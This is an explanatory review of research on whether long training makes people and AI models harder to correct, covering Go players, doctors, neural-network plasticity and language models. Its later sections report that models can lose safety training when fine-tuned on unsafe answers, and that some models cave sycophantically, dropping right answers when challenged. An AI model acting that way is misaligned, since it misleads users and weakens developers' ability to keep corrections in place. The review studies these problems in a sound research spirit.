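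These professional Go players had practised for years in a game with fixed rules, and they always found out who won. Those conditions are close to ideal by Kahneman and Klein's standards, yet the players' openings still contained mistakes they had not noticed. A game can last more than 200 moves, so the result is weak evidence of whether the eighth move was good. The players discussed their games afterwards, but with people who had learned the same openings. A mistake that everyone makes also doesn't cause anyone to lose more often than their rivals.

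The best players were not harder to correct. The top tenth improved by up to 45% and the bottom fifth by up to 49%. In a later study of opening patterns, *The dual edges of AI* (2025), Choi, Kang and colleagues found that the highest-ranked players changed more than the lowest-ranked. Before Leela, almost nobody played the pattern that later became the most popular. By 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 67% of the patterns that the top tenth of players used and 53% of those that the bottom tenth used. Choi and colleagues suggest that better players understand the program's moves more fully, which matters because the program doesn't explain them.

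Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players. Given the overall average, the older players must still have improved by about 0.6 points, so they also learned a great deal. They may have spent less time with the programs, which the researchers could not measure.

Part of the improvement probably came from memorisation, although Shin and colleagues ran tests that suggest it wasn't the whole explanation. Players can prepare an opening at home, but later positions are nearly always new, and the younger players' extra improvement was concentrated in the opening. It averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves of a game and 0.050 over the first 180. If each move counts equally, that leaves about 0.02 points per move after the first 30, a tenth as much.

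Nobody assigned the programs at random, and no group of professionals lacked access to them. But the improvement began abruptly when Leela appeared, and it was larger in China and South Korea than in Japan, where interest in the programs was lower. An earlier program, Crazy Stone, was much weaker than the professionals and had no visible effect when it came out in 2015. Choi and colleagues also cite a study of early chess computers, which helped only players who were weaker than the computer. So extra practice against a machine does not seem to be enough for top players, who need a source that is better at the game than they are.

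The Lebanese chess players also had a stronger adviser, but often kept their own wrong answers. They saw only the adviser's answers and had no way to question them. A Go professional who doubts a program's move can try their own move, watch the chance of winning fall, and see the reply that refutes it. They can repeat this in private as often as they like. This probably made corrections easier to accept as well as to notice. Go professionals also changed how they played in competition, and the improvement lasted for years.

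One drawback is that professionals now play more alike. The share of the four most common opening patterns rose from between 8% and 13% to as much as 37%. This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' finding that players make more new moves, since many players can adopt the same new move. Each player is right to copy a nearly perfect program, but if the program has a weakness, the players who copy it will now share it.

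### Practice that varies and practice that explains

Most professions have no equivalent of Leela, so their members may depend more on their training to stay open to correction. In 1986 the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts, who are fast and accurate at familiar tasks, from adaptive experts, who also understand why their methods work. For example, an adaptive baker knows that yeast works faster in warm dough, and shortens the rising time during a heatwave when a routine baker would still follow the recipe.

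Grotzer, Forshaw and Gonzalez, in *Developing Adaptive Expertise for Navigating New Terrain*, describe the early idea of adaptive expertise as knowing why established procedures work and being able to modify them or invent new ones. They note that some experts lack this flexibility and some novices have it. Later writers extended the term to include skill at learning entirely new subjects. Flexibility is part of both definitions, so saying that adaptive experts are flexible explains nothing. Researchers need to test whether particular kinds of training produce people who cope better with change.

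Hatano and Inagaki proposed three conditions that should help: the task varies naturally, people are not working only for a reward that makes experiments risky, and those around them value understanding as well as quick results. The first condition has the most experimental support.

In 1994 Kellie Green Hall and colleagues gave some college baseball players two extra batting sessions a week for six weeks. One group practised against each type of pitch in a separate block, while another faced the same pitches in random order. When the researchers tested them on pitches in random order, the random group had improved by 57%, the block group by 25% and players without extra practice by 6%. This is one of the few experiments on practice order with people who were already skilled. But it had only 30 players, and it tested whether they could cope with unpredictable pitches, not whether they could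 replace a bad swing.

The evidence for explaining the reasons behind a method is weaker. Jeffrey Cheung and colleagues taught 30 medical students to perform a lumbar puncture (inserting a needle into the lower back to collect spinal fluid). Half watched a video that showed the steps, and half watched one that also explained the reasons for the main ones. The second group understood the procedure better, and students who understood more tended to do better later, including on an unfamiliar version of the task. But the two groups' overall performance did not differ significantly. With 15 students per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

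Letting trainees make mistakes may work better. In 2008 Nina Keith and Michael Frese combined 24 experiments on training that encourages people to explore and treats errors as useful. Compared with other training, it improved performance by 0.44 standard deviations on average. The benefit was 0.80 on tasks that required a new solution, and only 0.20 on tasks like the ones people had practised. We would expect this difference if the training taught people to adapt. But most of the trainees were beginners, and making a routine expert adaptive after 20 years may be much harder.

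If these results carry over to experts, varied practice should mainly help them change what they do, because they would have more than one method ready. It may do less to make them accept correction, since someone who has mastered several methods may still ignore advice.

### Making doctors look for evidence against their diagnosis

Structured reflection is meant to make people question their first answer. In Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt's version for doctors, the doctor writes down a diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those that should be present but are not. The doctor then does the same for other possible diagnoses before choosing one.

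In an experiment published in 2008, 42 junior doctors diagnosed some cases quickly and others after reflection, which included looking for evidence against their first answer. Reflection made them more accurate on complex cases but not on simple ones. If the first answer is usually right, checking it this way mostly wastes time.

A second experiment, published in 2010, bears more directly on whether experience makes people rigid. Mamede and colleagues had 36 junior doctors look at several cases and then diagnose new ones, some of which resembled a disease they had just seen but had a different cause. Doctors in their second year of specialist training did worse on these misleading cases than on the others, apparently because their extra experience made the recent disease come to mind more easily. First-year doctors did not do worse. When the doctors went through the misleading cases again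 using structured reflection, their accuracy improved. But there was no comparison group that reviewed the cases without structured reflection, so the improvement might have come from taking a second look of any kind.

Telling doctors to be careful does not seem to make their diagnoses more accurate. In 2014 Geoffrey Norman and colleagues asked 204 junior doctors to diagnose 20 cases on a computer, after telling some to work quickly and others to be thorough. The thorough group took longer on each case, but both groups got about 45% right. A warning did not help Wiley's baseball fans find better answers either.

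A later experiment by Mamede and colleagues supports this explanation. They taught some doctors which findings distinguish diseases that look alike. A week later, these doctors were less likely than others to be misled by a similar case they had recently seen. Reflection probably works the same way, by making doctors search for details that separate one disease from another. A doctor who has never learned those details may not find the mistake by reflecting.

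Structured reflection therefore helps people notice what they missed, but only when they already know enough to recognise the right answer. All of these doctors were still in training and worked on written cases. Senior doctors know more, so they might gain more from structured reflection, but they may also be less willing to fill in the form.

### Humility and learning goals

*Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* proposed that experts become inflexible because they feel pressure to prove themselves, and that humility and a wish to learn protect against this. It tested these ideas with a survey at an American health organisation. The analysis covered 57 employees, who rated their own expertise, humility, goals and adaptability. Colleagues also rated them.

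The survey also included a less direct measure of flexibility. For each of eight situations, participants ranked four ways of responding, such as analysing the situation or relying on their feelings. The more their rankings changed between situations, the higher they scored. The table shows how strongly each characteristic correlated with the three measures of flexibility.

| | Own rating of adaptability | Colleagues' rating of adaptability | Ranking measure |
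|---|---|---|---|
| Own rating of expertise | 0.36 | −0.11 | −0.28 |
| Own rating of humility | 0.41 | 0.01 | −0.24 |
| Own rating of learning goals | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| Colleagues' rating of humility | −0.06 | 0.91 | 0.17 |

People who rated themselves as expert, humble or eager to learn also rated themselves as adaptable. Their colleagues did not rate them as any more adaptable, and on the ranking measure they scored slightly less flexible, if anything. Self-ratings and colleagues' ratings of adaptability were almost uncorrelated (0.06), so at least one of them must be a poor measure of adaptability.

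Colleagues' ratings have problems too. Their ratings of humility and adaptability correlated at 0.91, about as high as one would expect from asking the same question twice. People who like a colleague may rate them highly on everything, and the humility questionnaire included statements about seeking critical feedback and being willing to learn from others, which are already close to adaptability.

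The survey's main conclusion was that humility weakens the link between expertise and inflexibility. Five of 12 analyses showed signs of this, and one of six showed a similar effect of learning goals, but the standard of evidence was looser than usual because the sample was small. None of these six positive results involved the ranking measure. That measure is not ideal either, since someone who analyses every situation would score low even if they changed their mind whenever the analysis proved them wrong.

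Self-reported flexibility is weak evidence because people who miss corrections don't know how many they have missed. An expert who rejected ten good suggestions last year may remember them as bad ones and honestly say that they always listen to good advice.

The studies of psychologists and forecasters provide better evidence because they recorded how people revised their beliefs, but they found only correlations with humility and open-mindedness. Humility would most plausibly help people accept a correction once they have heard it. To test that, researchers could randomly assign experts to a programme meant to increase humility, then give them sound and unsound corrections in their own field and record which ones they follow.

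## Whether long training makes artificial networks harder to change

Researchers can test whether long training makes an artificial network harder to correct by saving copies of it at different points in training, then fine-tuning each copy's parameters on the same new examples.

Plasticity is a network's capacity to keep learning from new data. Developers first pretrain a language model on a vast amount of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, often to make it follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. If long pretraining reduces plasticity, fine-tuning should work less well on models that were pretrained for longer.

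Newer models have usually trained for longer, have more parameters and perform better than older ones. This makes length of training, size and measured competence easy to confuse, as a doctor's years in practice, age and skill are. But length of training, size and competence have different effects, and only competence corresponds to expertise.

### Networks that stop learning

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known demonstration of the effect of long training. The researchers gave image-recognition networks thousands of small tasks, one after another. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 examples, and the researchers then tested it on 200 new pictures. The tasks did not get harder, so a fall in accuracy would mean that the network had become worse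 at learning.

The networks got up to 88% of the test pictures right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs, and some did worse. In another experiment, a network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures, but after 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

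These networks performed worse on new tasks as training went on, so the results show that a network can lose plasticity without gaining expertise.

Dohare and colleagues found two main changes inside the networks. Many units, which each compute one number from their inputs, had become almost inactive. Training adjusts a unit's connections according to their effect on the error, so a unit that never responds gets no adjustment and stays inactive. The connection weights had also grown, so a training step of a given size changed them proportionally less.

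The remedy was to track how much each unit contributed and occasionally reset the least useful one to random starting values. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, this meant resetting about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 training steps. The reset unit's outgoing connections start at zero, so the reset does not disrupt what the network has already learned. Networks trained this way kept their plasticity, so long training doesn't have to make a network unable to learn. Penalising large weights also helped in many cases.

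In a simpler task, the researchers also varied the number of units per layer from 100 to 10,000. The smaller networks lost the most plasticity, but even the largest lost some.

### The same test on language models

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) varied model size and length of training separately. The researchers trained language models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for each language, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and measured how quickly the copy's errors fell.

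For the larger models, the first few cycles made Vietnamese easier to learn. Eventually, though, every model began to learn it more slowly. The two smallest models got worse straight after the first cycle, while one with 83 million parameters got worse only after the seventh. The researchers fitted a formula to the point where the decline began:

*T* = 0.000013 × *P*^0.827

where *T* is the number of 5-billion-token stretches of training and *P* is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent individual tokens. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by about 77%. So larger models can train for longer before losing plasticity, but not in proportion to their size.

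The decline was small enough that differences between the languages often obscured it. It also appeared in three small models that trained on all eight languages mixed together, so it does not require sudden changes of task. The two internal changes from the earlier work did not fully explain it. The model with 12 million parameters lost the most plasticity, but its share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. The weights of a model with 106 million parameters shrank for several cycles while its learning got worse.

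### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar problem in OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model that people use. Its developers had published copies from many points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the later copies were always better. But after the researchers fine-tuned the copies to follow instructions, the one trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. It was no better than a copy trained on half as much text.

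The decline began after about 2.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining", though the loss was only 2% or 3%. A version with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that was about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model.

To explain the decline, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models for different lengths of time and then added random noise to their parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models trained for longer. They also worked out why this happens in a simplified network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Learning a pattern of strength *s* reduces the network's error by *s*². But noise can then damage that pattern too, which adds *c* × *s* to the error, where *c* depends on the amount of noise and the size of the network.

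Suppose *c* is 0.5. Learning a pattern of strength 2 removes 4 units of error and adds 1 when noise is added, a net reduction of 3. Learning a pattern of strength 0.2 removes 0.04 and adds 0.1, a net increase of 0.06. More training on weak patterns like the second therefore improves the network only if nobody changes it afterwards, and otherwise makes it worse.

The small models showed the same pattern under fine-tuning as under random noise. The paper's title is a little misleading, because the overtrained models did change when researchers fine-tuned them. They also lost more of their existing abilities in the process, so they were more fragile than rigid. Using smaller training steps reduced the damage, though sometimes the model then learned less of the new task. Mixing some of the original text into later training also helps, according to *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*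 (2026).

When extrapolated, the formula from the Vietnamese experiment is roughly consistent with these results. It predicts that a model with 1 billion parameters will start to lose plasticity after 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion. Some models have already trained on more than that, such as Llama-3-8B, which trained on 15 trillion. But a 7-billion-parameter model is 22 times larger than any the researchers tested, and learning Vietnamese more slowly is not quite the same problem as forgetting more during fine-tuning.

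### Length of training or the way it ends

The number of tokens may not be the cause. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, as pretraining goes on. A later copy of OLMo-1B had therefore trained on more tokens and also taken more small steps.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) examined models including SmolLM3-3B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only towards the end. The model's sensitivity to noise stayed about the same during the constant period, then rose sharply when the rate fell. The amount it forgot during fine-tuning jumped at the same time. The researchers conclude that the falling learning rate, more than the number of tokens alone, causes overtraining, but they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

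This probably isn't the whole explanation. In the controlled experiments by Springer and colleagues, the learning rate fell to zero for every model, and those that had trained on more text were still more sensitive. But a longer schedule also contains more small steps, so this comparison does not fully separate the two causes.

Researchers also disagree about whether copies of a model saved late in training are worse at learning new things or only forget more. Kim, Lee and colleagues (*Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, 2024) took copies of OLMo from different points in pretraining and trained them further on medical abstracts. They mixed in 130 passages about invented people and things, each of which appeared ten times. Later copies learned fewer of the invented facts and lost more of their old knowledge. Rofin and colleagues, by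 contrast, describe late copies as quicker both to learn and to forget. But they measured how far a model's internal representations moved during fine-tuning, and a model can change a great deal without retaining a particular fact.

Kim and colleagues found that later copies relied on fewer of the model's internal memory units. When they made idle units more active, the final copy learned more and forgot less, but still did not match an earlier copy. They recommend adding new knowledge to a copy from about halfway through pretraining, which is already competent but still learns well.

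### Separating length, size and competence

Most of these studies used copies saved during a single training run, so the earlier copies had not finished their training schedule. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) avoided this by training more than 100 models from scratch, each with a complete schedule. After pretraining, they trained the models on mathematical text, then on 100,000 solved maths problems, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. The table shows the share of maths test problems the models solved.

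| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | After solved problems | After reinforcement learning | Gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 12.1% | 18.0% | 5.9 points |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 12.8% | 17.5% | 4.7 points |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 14.1% | 20.1% | 6.0 points |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 11.3% | 15.7% | 4.4 points |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 22.0% | 27.8% | 5.8 points |

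Four times as much pretraining raised the smaller model's final score by only about 2 points. Quadrupling the number of parameters did not improve the score at 80 billion tokens but improved it greatly at 160 billion.

The last column is more relevant to correction. It shows that reinforcement learning added between 4 and 6 points whatever the model's size or length of pretraining. The larger model ended with a much higher score because it was ahead before reinforcement learning began, so its final score is not evidence that it was easier to change. These results also don't rule out overtraining, because the longest run used 320 tokens per parameter and the decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500.

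Too much fine-tuning on the same examples may do more harm. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the solved problems up to 32 times, later reinforcement learning improved it less. The model might have become harder to change, or it might already have learned most of what it could from such problems.

Measured competence can also vary while model size and training length stay the same. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. Among 1-billion-parameter models trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the one with the usual setting of 0.1 predicted text most accurately after pretraining, but the one with a setting of 0.3 did best on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. A developer who chose between them by their accuracy after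 pretraining would therefore have got worse results on those tasks.

This is some of the clearest evidence that competence and plasticity are separate. The model that was more competent at the end of pretraining benefited less from further training because a single setting affected both competence and plasticity, not because it was more competent. The result also fits Dohare and colleagues' finding that keeping weights small helps networks stay plastic.

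### Larger models need fewer examples

The strongest evidence against the idea that capable models are hard to change comes from research on how many examples they need. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) compared pretrained models with new ones of the same size and calculated how much extra data the new models would need to do as well. For example, if a pretrained model learned as much from 1,000 examples as a new one did from 20,000, pretraining would have been worth 19,000 examples. When fine-tuning data were scarce, this benefit grew steadily with the number of parameters.

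Larger models have a similar advantage in reinforcement learning. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that they learned mathematical reasoning from fewer examples, although each increase in size helped less than the one before. Larger models are usually more competent too, so we can't tell from either result whether size or competence makes learning faster.

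This is compatible with overtraining because the comparisons are different. A copy of OLMo-1B trained on 3 trillion tokens may be slightly worse after fine-tuning than one trained on 2.3 trillion, but it is still far easier to teach than an untrained network, because pretraining gives a model most of what it needs to learn from a correction. The evidence of harm concerns the last part of a very long training run.

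Some corrections depend on whether the model already does the right thing occasionally. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, a 2026 paper, reports an experiment with two versions of a model. Before reinforcement learning, the original showed the desired behaviour 3.9% of the time, and a fine-tuned version showed it 26.6% of the time. With a dense reward, which gave frequent guidance, both came to show the behaviour more than 85% of the time. With a sparse reward, only the fine-tuned version learned it. Developers might mistake the original model for a rigid one, when it had too few successes to learn from.

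### Drifting back after alignment training

A correction also has to last. Alignment training is fine-tuning meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, for example by refusing to help with crimes. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. In their theory, any further training disturbs the effects of alignment much more than those of pretraining, because pretraining uses far more data. They compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further.

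In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on up to 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples were safer at first, but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The initial drop was also faster in larger models (across sizes from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters) and in copies of a model that had pretrained for longer (from 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens).

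The larger models may have become unsafe faster because they were easier to change, not because their pretraining pulled them back. Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, and the unsafe answers were also examples to learn from.

In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues tested whether undoing fine-tuning is easier than continuing it. They saved model copies from different stages of fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers, which undoes fine-tuning, produced a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions used different answers as targets, so the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to predict.

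Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that bad behaviour is just as easy to reverse. When they trained models to give harmful answers and then retrained them on harmless ones, the harmful behaviour largely disappeared within a few steps. So models don't seem to resist good behaviour in particular. The researchers also found that models returned rapidly to their starting point however long the first round of fine-tuning had lasted, whereas Ji and colleagues found that more alignment training led to a faster reversal.

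Models trained for safety on answers that all followed one template became less safe than models trained on varied answers. They also lost their safety faster during later training, even when that training was unrelated to safety and the researchers compared models at the same level of safety. A developer can therefore make a correction last longer by training the model on many different examples of it.

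The first round of training also affected later learning, even after its effects on behaviour had been reversed. Huang and colleagues trained models to be safe, reversed the training until their behaviour returned to its starting point, and then repeated the safety training. The models learned faster the second time, and the longer the first round had been, the faster they learned. The same happened with harmful behaviour. Two models could therefore behave equally well in every test, yet one could need much less training to become harmful because it had been harmful before.

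## How language models respond to correction in conversation

Most corrections to language models come as text in a conversation, such as a user's objection or a program's error message, rather than through fine-tuning.

A model that accepts good corrections and one that gives in to anybody can change their answers equally often after a challenge, so counting changes, the obvious measure of responsiveness, doesn't distinguish them. Suppose three models each get 70 out of 100 questions right. A tester replies "Are you sure?" to every answer, and each model changes 20 answers. Assume for simplicity that every wrong answer a model changes becomes right.

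| | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers dropped | Correction rate | Cave rate | Gap | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18 of 30 | 2 of 70 | 60% | 3% | 57 points | 86 |
| Model B | 6 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 20% | 20% | 0 points | 62 |
| Model C | 2 of 30 | 18 of 70 | 7% | 26% | −19 points | 54 |

The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that a model repairs, and the cave rate is the share of right answers that it drops. A model responds well to correction if its correction rate is much higher than its cave rate. Model B repairs a fifth of its wrong answers and drops a fifth of its right ones, so the two rates are equal. Its score still falls by 8 points because it started with more right answers than wrong ones.

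### Room to reconsider

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both rates in four models with between 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models answered four-option questions, mostly from MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions. Lee then challenged right and wrong answers alike with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", without giving reasons. Lee also varied how much a model could write before giving its final answer, from 96 tokens (about 70 words) to 1,024. The table shows the MMLU results for the three models tested with both short and long replies.

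| Model | Reply limit in tokens | Right at first | Correction rate | Cave rate | Gap | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 | 65.8% | 12.3% | 8.4% | 3.9 | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 | 66.0% | 43.2% | 13.6% | 29.6 | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 70.2% | 21.8% | 13.0% | 8.8 | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 70.5% | 43.1% | 12.6% | 30.5 | +3.8 points |
| OLMo-2 7B | 256 | 59.0% | 27.3% | 16.9% | 10.4 | +1.2 points |
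| OLMo-2 7B | 1,024 | 59.0% | 33.7% | 19.7% | 14.0 | +2.2 points |

With room for a long reply, the two Qwen models corrected two to three and a half times as many wrong answers as they did without it, while the rate at which they gave up right answers changed much less. Random switching does not explain this result, because a model that always moved to another option at random would correct a third of its wrong answers but also give up every right one.

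With short replies, the Qwen models' scores fell even though the gap was positive. Lee gives a rule for when this happens. A challenge to every answer raises a model's score only if the share it got right at first is below

*c* ÷ (*c* + *k*)

where *c* is the correction rate and *k* is the cave rate. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this works out at 76%. A model with the same two rates that was right 90% of the time would lose about 8 points. Comparing scores before and after a challenge can therefore make a better model look more sycophantic than a worse one, just as comparing how far scores fall can make an expert look less adaptable than a novice.

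Lee also tried to stop the models from caving by altering their internal activity. When Qwen3-4B had to answer without reasoning first, this reduced its cave rate from 6.1% to zero, but its correction rate also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. A developer who measured only caving would have thought the sycophancy was fixed, when the model had become less likely to change any answer, right or wrong. The two behaviours seem to share a cause when replies are short, because internal signals that predicted which wrong answers a model would correct also helped to predict which right answers it would drop. With long replies, these signals added nothing to what the model's confidence already predicted.

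The wording of a model's reply to a challenge is a poor guide to whether its answer changes. OLMo-2 opened 80% of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only 20% of its correct answers.

All four models are small, and larger ones may respond differently to an empty challenge. But the effect of reply length is large enough to cast doubt on any test of sycophancy that makes a model answer immediately.

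### Feedback that was nearly as good as possible

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond to feedback that, unlike "Are you sure?", contains almost everything they need to correct a mistake. One model tried to solve problems in mathematics, science and general knowledge. When it failed, a second model, which had a nearly complete correct solution, wrote feedback on the mistake, and the first model tried again, up to ten times.

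A model that made full use of such feedback should have eventually solved nearly all the problems. Every model levelled off below that, including Claude 3.7, one of the strongest at the time. To find out why, the researchers had another model classify the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved. Depending on the set of problems, it attributed between 63% and 100% of these failures to Claude not acting on good feedback, and at most 31% to flaws in the feedback. People who checked a sample agreed with 96% of its classifications.

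Some of the resistance came from the model repeating answers it had already tried. In one attempt to reduce this, the researchers generated 25 new answers each time and discarded any repeats. Scores rose, but not to the level the model should have reached by making full use of the feedback.

The researchers also tested whether models are hardest to correct when they are confident, and the result depended on how they measured confidence. An early version of the paper used the average probability that a model gave to the tokens in its first answer. On five-digit multiplication, this did not predict how much the model improved. The published version used semantic entropy, which is low when a model gives answers with the same meaning each time it is asked. By this measure, confident answers were harder to correct. Semantic entropy is the more convincing measure, since token probabilities can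 be low simply because there are several ways to word the same answer.

People in the hypercorrection experiments showed the opposite pattern and were more likely to fix the mistakes they had been sure of. But they saw the right answer and only had to remember it, while the models had to work it out from comments on their mistakes.

The researchers found no consistent link between how familiar Llama 3.3 was with a subject and how easily its mistakes about that subject could be corrected. They asked the model about people and things that varied in popularity, using Wikipedia page views as a rough guide to how often they appeared in its training data. If heavy exposure made a model rigid, its mistakes about popular subjects should have been the hardest to correct.

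A model's own first answer can also add to its confidence. Researchers can test this by removing the answer from the conversation and asking again, which they cannot do with a person, who would remember it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this method to study Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. The models favoured answers they had already chosen, which made them more confident and less likely to change their answers. But they also gave much more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed with them, which is inconsistent with Bayes' rule.

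So the same model can change its answers too rarely or too readily, depending on what is in the conversation. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found more broadly that language models are largely inconsistent in how they update their beliefs on new evidence. High confidence doesn't reliably keep a model from dropping a right answer either. In Lee's tests, even with long replies, Qwen3-4B dropped 11% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence.

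### Repeating what has just failed

Many language models now work as agents, which act by writing commands, or tool calls, for other software to carry out. If a call fails, the software usually adds the call and its error message to the conversation to help the model avoid repeating the mistake. Gumaan (2026) found in *Feedback That Backfires* that this can make the model more likely to repeat it.

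Gumaan tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. For each test, Gumaan took a correct call, introduced a typical mistake such as leaving out a required detail, and measured how likely a model was to write that faulty call before and after the conversation showed it failing. The models' most likely output was never an exact copy of the faulty call before the failure, but it was 19% of the time afterwards. Measured against three alternatives, the faulty call's share of the probability rose from 6% to 54%.

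The zero is partly a result of the design, because Gumaan, not the models, made the mistakes. The 19% is an average over six models whose rates varied widely. Three SmolLM2 models copied the call exactly 43%, 41% and 27% of the time, a fourth model did so 3% of the time, and the other two never did. But the faulty call became more likely in all six.

To check whether the models had misunderstood the error messages, Gumaan replaced each message with an acknowledgement that did not mention success or failure. 83% of the effect remained, so most of it came from having the text of the call in the conversation. In a second set of tests, on repairing computer programs, the error messages did make the models slightly less likely to repeat the faulty code, but far too weakly to outweigh their tendency to copy it.

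This explains why only some remedies worked. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect and almost eliminated exact copies. Telling the model not to repeat a failed call did not help. Deleting the failed attempt was worse than leaving it in. It made exact repeats 2.6 times as common when the models worked through whole tasks, because the model then received exactly the same text that had led to the mistake.

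Within a model family, larger models copied less. Gumaan warns against using these results to predict the size at which the problem would disappear, because leaving out a single model moves the estimate from 20 billion parameters to 79 billion.

Larger models also repeat themselves when they are stuck. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write texts that met exact conditions, such as containing certain phrases and a set number of words. After each draft, a program listed everything still wrong, and the model could revise up to eight times. Depending on the type of condition, between 79% and 90% of failed runs included an exact copy of an earlier draft.

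The researchers deleted all but the latest draft and feedback for two models that had got stuck this way on word counts. The models became 42 and 49 percentage points more likely to produce something new on the next attempt, but their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 22% and 8%. On other tasks, deleting the history sometimes made models more likely to stay stuck. Repetition may therefore be as much a result of a model's failure to find the solution as a cause of it.

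This looks like the Einstellung effect, since an earlier solution keeps returning after it has failed. The few studies that test for that effect by name are less informative. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) used puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which players sort 16 clues into four groups and some clues seem to fit a group they don't belong to. These clues misled the models of that time, much as other misleading clues did Wiley's baseball fans, but today's models are far more capable.

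*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) gave Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mathematical problems, with worked examples that might have fixed them on one method. Unlike with Luchins's volunteers, the examples made the models more accurate and did not change how many steps they took. The paper still concludes that the models showed signs of a mental set, because they needed several steps for problems that people can solve in one. This is weak evidence, since language models do much of their reasoning by writing out steps, and a model that writes several has not necessarily overlooked a shorter method.

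### Whether more capable models use feedback better

More capable models usually end up with better answers after feedback, but they often gain fewer points than weaker models, which can make them look less responsive. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a larger one, Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers inserted an error into answers to hard questions, then had both models try to improve the answers with and without feedback about the error. Both models also tried to improve answers that real users had complained about. The last column of the table divides each model's gain by the share of problems it did not solve without feedback.

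| | Solved without feedback | Solved with feedback | Gain | Gain as a share of unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 35.2 points | 61% |
| Inserted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 9.3 points | 68% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% | 27 points | 36% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% | 19 points | 63% |

The small model gained more points in both tests, but it had far more to fix. By the measure in the last column, the larger model made better use of the feedback, especially from real users. The figures for real complaints are less reliable because another model judged whether each problem was solved, and its judgments agreed only weakly with those of human checkers.

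*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports an "accuracy-correction paradox". When models tried to fix their own mistakes without outside help, the most accurate one, a DeepSeek model that was right 94% of the time, fixed only 17% of its mistakes, while GPT-3.5 fixed 27% and a Claude model 29%. This comparison has a similar difficulty, because a model that is right 94% of the time makes only six mistakes per 100 questions, and those are probably on the hardest ones. The same experiment gives a better reason to separate noticing a mistake from fixing it, since GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its mistakes and the Claude model only 10%, yet they fixed about the same share.

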